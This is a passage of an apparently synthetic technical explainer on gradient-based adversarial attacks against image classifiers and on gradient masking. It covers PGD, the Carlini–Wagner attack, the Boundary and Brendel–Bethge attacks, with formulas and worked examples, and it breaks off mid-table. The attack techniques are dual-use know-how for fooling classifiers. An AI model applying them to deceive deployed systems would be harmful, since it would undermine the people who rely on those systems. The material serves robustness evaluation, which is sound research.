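# Gradient attacks that follow the decision boundary, and whether they avoid gradient masking

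## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-studied cases are photographs. For example, an otherwise accurate neural network might recognize a dog in one picture but label a nearly identical picture a cat. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which people can't see.

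Researchers find such inputs with attacks, which take a clean image (the unaltered original) and search for a nearby image that the classifier mislabels. Most attacks follow gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to an image gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter, and anyone with the network's weights can compute it with one backward pass. On some models these gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a model look safer than it is, because attacks fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. One family of gradient attacks starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels and moves towards the clean image along the border between the right label and a wrong one. Their designers expect gradients to be more reliable along this border.

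### Margins, boundaries and distances

A classifier takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score $Z_i(x)$ for each class $i$. These raw scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one, without changing their order, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the correct class, the margin is its score minus that of the strongest wrong class:

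$$m(x) = Z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x)$$

Suppose a network scores a dog picture 5.0 for dog, 3.2 for cat and less for everything else. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, here 1.8, and an attacker has to find a change to the picture that closes that gap. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is exactly zero. For a greyscale image of two pixels, the boundary could be drawn as a curve on paper. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, it is a surface in 268,203 dimensions that nobody can look at directly, so attackers learn about it point by point, from scores and gradients.

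An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if it has to produce one particular wrong label.

"Slightly" also needs a measure. Write $\delta$ for the change, so that the altered image is $x + \delta$. The usual measures are the Lp norms,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

with four choices of $p$ in common use. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes and L2 is ordinary Euclidean length. L0 and L-infinity are limiting cases which the formula does not give directly: L0 counts the altered pixels, and L-infinity is the largest single change. Take a grey image of four pixels and two ways of altering it.

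| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The change to two pixels is smaller under L0 and L1, while the change spread over all four is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. Which adversarial example is closest therefore depends on the norm, and an attack can do well under one norm and badly under another. Carlini and Wagner add that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

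### The two attack problems

An attacker wants the classifier to be badly wrong and the change to be small, and the two wishes conflict. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient attacks, sort the methods by how they settle the conflict. A fixed-budget attack accepts a maximum distance $\varepsilon$ in advance and looks for the worst error within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

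Here $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. A minimum-norm attack asks only that the label flip, and makes the change as small as it can:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) \le 0, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

The formula counts a tie as an error. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, the solution of the minimum-norm problem lies on the decision boundary, at least where the scores vary continuously. If the altered image lay past the boundary, the attacker could shrink the change slightly and still fool the classifier. A fixed-budget attack does not have to stop at the boundary and usually goes as far past it as the budget allows.

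A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each test image, and the share of images that the classifier still gets right is its robust accuracy at that $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and these distances determine robust accuracy at every $\varepsilon$. Cinà and colleagues get distances from fixed-budget attacks too, by running each attack at several budgets and keeping the smallest that works.

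**Projected gradient descent.** PGD is the standard fixed-budget attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it at a random point within the permitted distance of the clean image and repeat one update under the L-infinity norm:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to at most $\varepsilon$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

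Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different places but with nearly the same final loss, so the researchers conjectured that no attack limited to gradients of the loss would find much worse errors than PGD does. However, the experiment used only networks that had gone through ordinary or adversarial training, and later work on masking gives good reason to doubt that the conjecture extends to models with masked gradients.

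**The Carlini–Wagner attack.** This minimum-norm attack replaces the hard requirement that the label flip with a penalty. Carlini and Wagner wrote it for targeted attacks; in the untargeted form, with the L2 norm, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(m(x+\delta),\, 0\big)$$

While the classifier still labels the image correctly, the second term pushes the image towards the boundary and the first pulls it back towards the original. Once the label flips, the second term is zero and only the first still acts, so the search settles near the boundary. A confidence setting above zero forces the attack further past the boundary. At the default of zero, the result is generally close to it, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also notes.

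If the constant $c$ is too small, the label never flips, and if it is too large, the attack finds the easiest flip with little regard for distance. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest value that works, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each in their comparison of losses. Each attack run starts at the clean image or at random points close to it. The attack ends near the boundary, but it takes its early gradients elsewhere and must get through those steps before being near the boundary can help.

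The choice of loss matters along the path from the clean image to the adversarial one. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With randomly chosen target classes, the average L2 distance to the adversarial examples was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit margin. They attribute this to the large change in the cross-entropy gradient, which averaged $2^{-20}$ around the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end. The target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line between the two images, so one value of $c$ can work for the whole search.

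### Why a failed attack proves little

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, the true minimal distance is at most 0.5 and may be far less. Every attack's result is therefore an upper bound on the minimal distance. Robust accuracy computed from attacks is also an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused the model to misclassify some of the images that survived. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, notes that a security guarantee needs a lower bound, which attacks do not supply.

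A high robust accuracy can therefore come from a strong defence or a weak attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Adversarial Frontiers* about AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind a widely used robustness ranking. The error can be large. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded against it on every image.

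Formal verification, which reasons about a network mathematically, can in principle avoid misleading attack results. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used it to construct adversarial examples and prove that no closer ones exist. But in practice, sound lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example are much harder to obtain than attacks are to run. Most evaluations still rely on attacks, and researchers usually guard against misleading results by trying more and better attacks.

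### Gradient masking

More computing time can often fix an attack that fails because it uses too few steps or a poor step size, but gradient masking is harder to overcome. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term for defences that produce a model without useful gradients, and gave the nearest-neighbour classifier as an example. This classifier gives an input the label of the closest stored image. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the closest image the same, so the output does not change and the attack has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can look for them by training a smooth substitute model on the classifier's answers and attacking the substitute. The examples that fool the substitute often fool the classifier too.

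Gradient masking can be unintentional. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, and distinguishes three forms.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect, typically because the model contains an operation that can't be differentiated, such as rounding. Goodfellow considers a step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before the network sees it. Ordinary digital images have about that precision anyway, so the classifier works as before, but the slope of the rounding function is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels, where it is undefined. An attacker who knows about the rounding can recover useful gradients by running the model as it is but ignoring the rounding when computing gradients.

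*Stochastic gradients* come from models that use randomness when they classify. If a network adds fresh noise to its weights at every run, the gradient from one run reflects that run's noise as well as the image. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, measured the effect on a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with one version of the noise. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without noise.

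*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise in very long computations. By the chain rule, the gradient of a chain of steps is the product of the steps' gradients, so if each of a hundred steps halves it, less than one part in $10^{30}$ remains. Defences that pass every image through a long clean-up loop before classifying it, as PixelDefend does, can have this effect. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is small, but if the computer rounds the gradient to zero, PGD has no direction to follow.

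These are common faults. Of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined from a single machine-learning conference in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients; the team broke six of them completely and one partially, with attacks fitted to the defence in question. They also listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with access;
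- an attack with no limit on distance still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger budget brings no more successes.

Any of these five signs is good reason to suspect gradient masking, but their absence does not rule it out. The noise defence that Popovic and colleagues broke had shown none of them.

Adversarial training is the main defence that seems to work without masking. It fits the network's weights $\theta$ to adversarial examples generated during training, usually with PGD, to approximately solve $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)]$. Athalye and colleagues tested the version by Mądry and colleagues and believed it did not obfuscate gradients, so models of this type can serve as a comparison for masked ones.

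PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both start at or near the clean image, where a confident classifier has a large margin. The attack that Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) propose in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong, then follows the boundary, where they think gradients are most likely to be reliable. The jump from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-1}$ that Carlini and Wagner measured fits this idea. But that jump concerns cross-entropy, and they dealt with it by changing the loss while keeping the same starting point. Goodfellow's staircase is also just as flat near the boundary as elsewhere. With the same loss, step rule and computing budget, does an attack that stays near the boundary encounter less masking than one that starts at the clean image?

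## How the Brendel–Bethge attack follows the boundary

The Brendel–Bethge attack (2019) builds on the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It is decision-based, meaning that the attacker can send images to a classifier but sees only the predicted label, not the scores or the network's weights. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually moves it closer to the clean image while keeping the label wrong. The Brendel–Bethge attack does the same, but it uses gradients to calculate each step instead of trying random steps.

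### The Boundary Attack

If any wrong label will do, the Boundary Attack starts from noise. It draws every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and draws again if the classifier happens to give the noise the correct label. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label, the attack starts from any image that the classifier gives that label. It then repeats four actions:

1. Draw a random change to all the pixels and scale it to a small fraction of the current L2 distance to the clean image.
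2. Adjust the changed image so that it is exactly as far from the clean image as before. The result is a sideways move on a sphere around the clean image.
3. Move a little way inwards, towards the clean image.
4. Ask the classifier for a label. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise throw it away and try another random change from the old one.

The attack keeps only moves that bring the image closer to the clean image, so the distance between them never increases. In one example, the clean image shows a tiger cat and the attack starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 calls to the model, the picture looks like a cat to people, but the classifier still labels it a Dalmatian.

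The attack adjusts the sizes of its sideways and inward moves. If the current image lies on the boundary and the boundary is almost flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of all random sideways moves should end on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary bends too much over that length, and the attack shortens its sideways moves. If about half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts the inward move in the same way, based on that move's own success rate, and ends when the inward move has shrunk almost to zero. Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, starts both sizes at 0.01, multiplies or divides them by 1.5, and allows 25,000 steps by default.

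The Boundary Attack needs many calls to the model because each call gives only a yes-or-no answer. On ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, Brendel and colleagues counted 1.2 million forward passes per image, averaged over 20 images. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. But a defence can't stop the Boundary Attack by masking gradients, because the attack doesn't use them.

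Guessing steps at random is inefficient mainly because the attacker doesn't know which way the boundary runs. In an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, a random sideways step is nearly perpendicular to the most useful direction, so even a successful guess makes little progress. One backward pass computes the gradient of the margin, which gives the boundary's orientation for all pixels. The attacker can then calculate the best step along the boundary directly.

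### Finding a first point on the boundary

Brendel and colleagues suggest that the misclassified starting image in their 2019 attack can be random noise, a real image of another class, or the output of another attack. In their experiments they used real images. For each clean image, they chose the closest other image, by L2 distance, that the model labelled differently or, in a targeted attack, labelled as the target class.

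The starting image can be very far from the clean image, and it usually lies well inside the misclassified region. To reach the boundary, the attack runs a binary search between the two images. It checks the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval whose ends have different labels, and repeats up to 10 times. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the original interval. If the line between the two images crosses the boundary several times, the search may not find the crossing nearest the clean image.

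The code published in *BrendelBethge attacks* (Brendel, 2019) fills in some details. The search ends early if the scores of the correct class and the strongest wrong class differ by less than 10% of the correct class's score. How the code mixes the clean and starting images depends on the norm. For L2, it blends them in varying proportions. For L-infinity, it moves each pixel from its clean value towards its starting value, but never by more than a common limit. For L1, it reduces all the differences between the images by the same amount, so that small ones disappear. For L0, it copies some of the starting image's pixels into the clean image.

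The binary search uses only forward passes, so the attack reaches the boundary without computing any gradients. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, by contrast, need usable gradients from their first step.

### The gradient as the boundary's normal

Think of the margin as the height of a landscape, with the correctly classified images on land and the misclassified ones under water. The decision boundary is the shoreline. The gradient at a point on the shore points straight uphill, at a right angle to the water's edge, so anyone who knows the gradient also knows which way the shore runs. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the current image. At each step, the attack computes

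$$b = \nabla m(\tilde{x})$$

and uses $b$ as the normal of the boundary, the direction perpendicular to it.

The paper defines the margin with log-probabilities instead of the logits used in the earlier definition, but the two versions are equal. Taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same number from every logit, and this number cancels when one class's score is subtracted from another's. For targeted attacks, the paper subtracts the target class's score from that of the correct class, while Brendel's code subtracts it from that of the highest-scoring class other than the target. The code's version is safer because a third class might outscore both the correct class and the target.

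Brendel and colleagues point out that this is the same loss Carlini and Wagner had found most effective, so the choice of loss can't explain any advantage the new attack has over Carlini and Wagner's. But the PGD attack in Brendel and colleagues' comparison uses cross-entropy, so an advantage over PGD could come from the loss, the path the attack takes, or both.

### The step problem

The attack now looks for a step $s$ that brings the image as close as possible to the clean image $x$ without leaving the boundary:

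$$\min_{s}\; \|x - \tilde{x} - s\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \tilde{x}+s \le 1, \quad b^\top s = c, \quad \|s\|_2 \le r$$

The optimisation minimises the distance that remains after the step, in the attacker's chosen norm. The first constraint keeps every pixel value valid.

The second constraint places the new image on the boundary, or rather on a flat estimate of it. For a short step, the margin changes almost linearly:

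$$m(\tilde{x}+s) \approx m(\tilde{x}) + b^\top s$$

The new image lies on the estimated boundary if the right-hand side is zero, which requires $c = -m(\tilde{x})$.

The third constraint sets the trust region. The real boundary curves, so the flat estimate is good only near the current image, and the attack relies on it only within a distance $r$. This distance is an L2 length even when the attack minimises another norm. (The paper limits the squared length of the step to $r$, while the code limits the length itself, as in the formula above. A limit of 0.2 here would be 0.04 in the paper.)

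The published paper has $c = m(\tilde{x})$, without the minus sign. This must be a slip, because under the paper's own definitions a step with this $c$ would double the margin instead of removing it. For example, if a classifier for two-pixel images has the margin $1.4 - x_1 - 2x_2$, then $b = (-1, -2)$. At the image (0.8, 0.4) the margin is −0.2, and the attack should move back to the boundary. With the minus sign, the shortest permitted step leads to (0.76, 0.32), where the margin is zero. Without it, the step leads to (0.84, 0.48), where the margin is −0.4. Brendel's code uses the correct sign.

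The second constraint depends only on the ratio between the margin and its gradient. If a defence multiplies all its logits by 100, the margin and the gradient both grow a hundredfold, so the estimated boundary doesn't move. This could help the attack against models that mask gradients by changing the scale of their scores. But an attack that used the same constraint far from the boundary would benefit too.

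### Solving the step problem through its dual

At each step, the attack has to solve a new optimization problem with one unknown for each pixel value. Brendel and colleagues found general-purpose solvers too slow and numerically unstable in so many dimensions, so they derived their own algorithms from the dual problem, which has only two unknowns.

Under L2, it is convenient to minimise the squared distance, which has the same solution. Let $d = x - \tilde{x}$ be the step that would lead straight back to the clean image. The dual replaces two of the constraints with penalties:

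$$\|d - s\|_2^2 + \lambda\,(b^\top s - c) + \mu\,(\|s\|_2^2 - r^2), \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

The number $\lambda$ is a price for missing the estimated boundary, and $\mu$ is a price for a long step. Once both prices are fixed, the expression is a sum with a separate term for each pixel, so each pixel's best change no longer depends on the others. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s_i = \frac{d_i - \lambda b_i/2}{1+\mu}$$

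If this would take a pixel below 0 or above 1, the pixel stops at the limit. For any pair of Lagrange multipliers, the lowest value of the penalised expression is a lower bound on the minimum of the original problem. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this bound as high as possible. Under L2 the step problem is convex, so the best multipliers give the best step, provided that some step satisfies all the constraints.

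In the formula, $d_i$ pulls every pixel back toward its clean value. The term with $\lambda$ corrects this pull so that the image doesn't cross back into the correctly classified region, with the largest corrections to the pixels that affect the margin most. A positive $\mu$ shortens the step to fit within the trust region.

Brendel's code contains this calculation, but for L2 it also has a faster method. When no pixel hits its limit, the solution is the sum of two movements, one straight to the estimated boundary and one along it:

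$$s = \frac{c}{\|b\|_2^2}\,b \;+\; t\,\Big(d - \frac{b^\top d}{\|b\|_2^2}\,b\Big)$$

If the whole step fits within the trust region, $t$ is 1. Otherwise, the code keeps the first movement in full and reduces $t$ until the total length is $r$. If any pixels then exceed their limits, the code fixes them at those limits and solves the problem again for the remaining pixels, for up to 20 rounds.

### A two-pixel example

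This example uses the same classifier, with the margin $1.4 - x_1 - 2x_2$. The clean image is (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is 0.8, so the classifier labels it correctly. The binary search has ended at (0.8, 0.3), where the margin is $1.4 - 0.8 - 0.6 = 0$. This point is therefore on the boundary, 0.608 from the clean image. Each step can be at most 0.2 long.

The step back to the clean image would be $d = (-0.6, -0.1)$, but the attack has to stay on the boundary, so $b^\top s$ must be 0. This fixes $\lambda$ at 0.32, and the numerator of the formula becomes $(-0.44,\ 0.22)$. A step of this size would be 0.492 long. To bring it down to 0.2, $\mu$ has to be 1.46, and the step is

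$$s = \frac{(-0.44,\ 0.22)}{2.46} \approx (-0.179,\ 0.089)$$

The first pixel gets darker, which brings it closer to its clean value. The second gets brighter and moves away from its clean value. That is the cost of keeping the image misclassified, and for now it is worth paying. The attack repeats the calculation from each new position:

| | Position | Length of the step | L2 distance to the clean image |
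|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.800, 0.300) | – | 0.608 |
| After step 1 | (0.621, 0.389) | 0.200 | 0.462 |
| After step 2 | (0.442, 0.479) | 0.200 | 0.369 |
| After step 3 | (0.360, 0.520) | 0.092 | 0.358 |

At the third step, the best point on the line is less than 0.2 away, so $\mu$ falls to zero and the attack moves only as far as that point. The point is the optimum because the segment from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.36, 0.52) meets the boundary at a right angle, which means every other point of the boundary is further away. The gains shrink over the three steps (0.147, 0.092 and 0.012) because the angle between the boundary and the direction to the clean image widens towards a right angle as the attack approaches the optimum.

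The boundary in this example is a straight line, so the flat estimate is exact and the attack would have needed only one step without a trust region. On a real network, the estimate changes from point to point, so a single long step could end far from the boundary.

### Other norms

The closest adversarial example for the same classifier depends on the norm. Under L-infinity it is (0.467, 0.467), which changes both pixels by 0.267. Under L1 it is (0.2, 0.6), which changes only the second pixel, by 0.4. Brendel's code therefore has a separate solver for each norm.

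For L-infinity, the code guesses the largest change any pixel will need and keeps every pixel within that distance of its clean value. It then looks for the shortest step to the estimated boundary within these limits. If the step fits into the trust region, the code tries a smaller maximum; otherwise it tries a larger one, and about 20 guesses are enough.

The L1 solver uses the same two Lagrange multipliers, but the best change for each pixel has a different form. A pixel stays altered only if it affects the margin enough to outweigh the L1 distance it adds. Many pixels therefore return exactly to their clean values, and the attack finds changes that involve few pixels.

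L0 is harder because the number of altered pixels changes in whole steps and the step problem is no longer convex. The code first ignores the trust region. It restores the whole clean image, then changes pixels one at a time, starting with those that can affect the margin most, until the estimated margin is zero. If the resulting step is longer than the trust region allows, the code searches for $\lambda$ and $\mu$ with the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no derivatives. Under L0, the resulting step is not guaranteed to be the best one.

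### Repeating the step, and what the code adds

The algorithm published by Brendel and colleagues computes the gradient and the margin at the current image, solves the step problem, adds the step, and repeats until it reaches a maximum number of steps. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass. Brendel's code allows 100 rounds by default, and the current version in Foolbox allows 1,000, so a full run there takes at least 2,000 queries.

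The paper describes the trust region as the method's only setting, but the code has at least two others that affect the attack's path and are missing from the published algorithm.

One of them is an overshoot, with a default of 1.1, which makes the code aim slightly into the misclassified region. Exact steps to the boundary could easily end on the wrong side of it, where the classifier is right again and the image is useless to the attacker. With the default overshoot, the code aims for a margin of −0.02 whether it starts from −0.2 or 0.2.

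The other is momentum, with a default of 0.8. After the first step, the code computes the normal as 20% of the latest gradient plus 80% of the previous normal. This smooths out errors in single gradients but also makes the normal lag behind where the boundary curves. The smoothing could well matter for gradient masking. Popovic and colleagues defeated a noisy defence by averaging gradients over many draws of the noise, and momentum also averages gradients, though over different points along the route. If the attack did well against a noisy model, this averaging might be the reason, and the boundary might have little to do with it. In such a test, PGD with momentum would be a fairer comparison than plain PGD.

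The claim that the attack stays near the boundary depends on the size of the trust region. The 2019 code sets the radius by multiplying a setting, 1 by default, by the number of pixel values and the range of each. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the radius is 784. No two such images are more than 28 apart, so at this default the trust region doesn't restrict the attack. The code can halve the radius when progress stalls, but only with a one in ten chance at each step, and it takes several halvings before the limit has any effect. Foolbox now has a default of 0.001, which would give a radius of 0.784 if the scaling is still the same. Brendel writes in the code's comments that smaller values keep the attack closer to the boundary, so anyone testing whether it stays there should report this setting.

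Sometimes the trust region or the pixel limits prevent a step from reaching the estimated boundary. For that step, the code ignores the distance to the clean image and only tries to get closer to the boundary.

### What the method assumes, and where it can stop

The attack needs a starting image that the classifier gets wrong. By default it searches for one using noise, but this search can fail, and the attack then fails too, according to the usage notes in *brendel bethge attack*, a collection of example code. Users can instead supply other images from the dataset, and Foolbox picks one at random that the model labels differently. A poor choice of starting image can make a model look robust when the attack never got started, and this has affected some independent benchmarks.

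Even with a good start, the attack can end at a local minimum, a point on the boundary from which every short move along the boundary leads further from the clean image. If we add a small disc of misclassified images to the two-pixel example, centred at (0.2, 0.45) with radius 0.05, the closest adversarial example becomes (0.2, 0.4), at a distance of 0.2. But the attack would still take the same three steps and return a distance of 0.358, because it would find no sign of the disc along its route.

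In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image against a real network. The runs ended at two different minima, although these were at similar distances from the clean image. Researchers usually run such an attack several times and keep the closest result. For the 2019 comparisons, Brendel's team ran every attack five times on each image.

Brendel and colleagues also assume that a differentiable function describes the boundary, and say that they assume nothing else about it. The Brendel–Bethge attack needs the direction of the boundary, which it computes only from a backward pass. It therefore gives up the main advantage of its predecessor, the Boundary Attack, which works with any criterion that can be checked, whether or not it has a gradient.

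If the backward pass returns zeros, Brendel's code ends the run, because it stops as soon as the squared length of the gradient is below $10^{-13}$. A classifier that rounds each pixel value before using it, as in Goodfellow's example, would trigger this at the first step. Unless the attacker left the rounding out of the backward pass, the attack could return nothing better than the image from the binary search, even though it would be right next to the boundary.

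## The theoretical case for trusting gradients near the boundary

Brendel and colleagues (2019) offer little argument for their idea that gradients are more reliable near the boundary. They call the boundary "the most likely region to feature reliable gradient information" and add that attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, which pass through regions far from the boundary, might get stuck there because of obfuscated gradients. They prove neither claim, and they don't measure how gradient quality changes with distance from the boundary. A stronger case can start from two facts. The usual attack loss goes flat where the classifier is confident, and the margin's gradient is guaranteed to be perpendicular to the boundary only on the boundary itself.

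### Saturation

In terms of the scores, the cross-entropy loss that PGD usually follows is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. Its derivative with respect to a score is $p_i$ for a wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. The probabilities sum to one, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

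Each wrong class contributes the direction in which it would catch up with the correct class, weighted by its own probability. With only two classes, this becomes

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

The cross-entropy gradient then lies along the same line as the margin's gradient, and the two differ only in sign and length. The fraction in front depends on how confident the classifier is:

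| Margin $m$ | Weight $1/(1+e^m)$ |
|---|---|
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 18 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

Most networks run in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. At a margin of 110, the computer rounds the weight to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The weight is 0.5 on the boundary for any network.

Rounding can distort the gradient at much smaller margins. At a margin of 18, the correct class's probability is so close to 1 that single precision stores it as exactly 1, and software that computes $p_y - 1$ gets zero. The gradient then loses the part that lowers the correct class's score and keeps only the part that raises the wrong class's score. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of PGD's overestimate of robustness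 to underflow and rounding.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, describe a real case in which almost every component of the gradient was zero when they ran 100 steps of PGD against a defended network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After they divided all the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, PGD estimated the network's robustness much more accurately.

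The loss can saturate even in a network with no defence. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) trained some ordinary networks long past the point of best test loss. Away from the boundary, the loss gradients became so small that many were computed as zero. This fits Brendel and colleagues' claim well, but Burfitt and colleagues used only cross-entropy, so their results can't show whether another loss would also have gone flat.

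### The direction of the boundary

At an image with a margin of 3, for example, the margin's gradient is perpendicular to the surface where the margin is 3, which needn't run parallel to the decision boundary. An attack that starts at the clean image may therefore first move in a poor direction even if every gradient is exact.

This matters most for minimum-norm attacks. At the closest adversarial example under L2, the line from the clean image meets the boundary at a right angle, as in the two-pixel example. Comparing that line with the boundary's normal therefore tests whether the attack has reached this point. A fixed-budget attack doesn't need this test, because it only has to reach a negative margin within the permitted distance.

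The best-known mathematical result about gradients on the boundary comes from a label-only attack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, improve on the Boundary Attack by estimating the normal from labels. At a boundary point $x$, their attack draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length one, moves a small distance $\delta$ along each, and checks the label. It then averages the directions,

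$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the classifier gets the moved image wrong and −1 if it gets it right. Let $S$ be the negative of the margin, calculated from probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[v],\, \nabla S(x)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x)\|_2^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values. The smoothness assumption is that, near $x$, the gradient of $S$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. A cosine of 1 means that the average estimate points exactly along the normal, and the bound approaches 1 as $\delta$ shrinks.

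Suppose the gradient could change by its own length over a distance of 1, so that $L = \|\nabla S\|$. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, $\delta$ would then have to be below 0.0001 to guarantee a cosine of 0.9.

The attack also has to be extremely close to the boundary, because otherwise all the labels agree and their average contains almost no information about direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, so few random moves cross it. By Chen and colleagues' approximation, if $x$ is a tenth of $\delta$ from the boundary, fewer than one random move in ten million reaches the other side.

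A label-only attack therefore has a sound reason to stay near the boundary. That reason doesn't apply to an attacker who has the network's weights and can compute $\nabla S$ anywhere with a backward pass. The theorem assumes $\nabla S$ is the right target and bounds how well labels recover it. It doesn't compare $\nabla S$ near the boundary with $\nabla S$ elsewhere.

Another theorem in the same paper is closer to the Brendel–Bethge attack because it assumes the attacker has the true gradient. Each update moves along the gradient into the misclassified region, then returns to the boundary in a straight line towards the clean image. If the step at time $t$ is $t^{-q}$ times the current distance to the clean image, with $q$ between ½ and 1, the cosine of the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the clean image to the boundary point approaches 1, with an error of at most a constant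 times $t^{q-1}$. This bound shrinks fastest when $q$ is close to ½, and even then, reducing it by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many steps.

The updates converge to a point where the line and the boundary meet at a right angle, but this may be only a local minimum. The proof covers two classes and requires a smooth margin whose gradient is longer than some fixed positive number everywhere on the boundary. The theorem therefore assumes usable gradients on the boundary and can't be evidence for them.

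### Loss or location

Saturation looks like a good reason to stay near the boundary, but a change of loss removes it. If $j$ is the strongest wrong class, the margin's gradient is

$$\nabla m = \nabla z_y - \nabla z_j$$

with no probabilities to shrink it. At a margin of 110, the cross-entropy gradient is zero in single precision while the margin's gradient has its full length. The Carlini–Wagner attack therefore avoids softmax saturation from its first step, near the clean image.

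Yu and colleagues tested different losses within the same PGD attack, keeping the number of steps (100), the step sizes and the momentum fixed. The figures below are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distance of 8/255 for four of the defences they tested. AutoAttack, with at least 4,900 steps, is the reference.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | PGD, rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
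|---|---|---|---|---|
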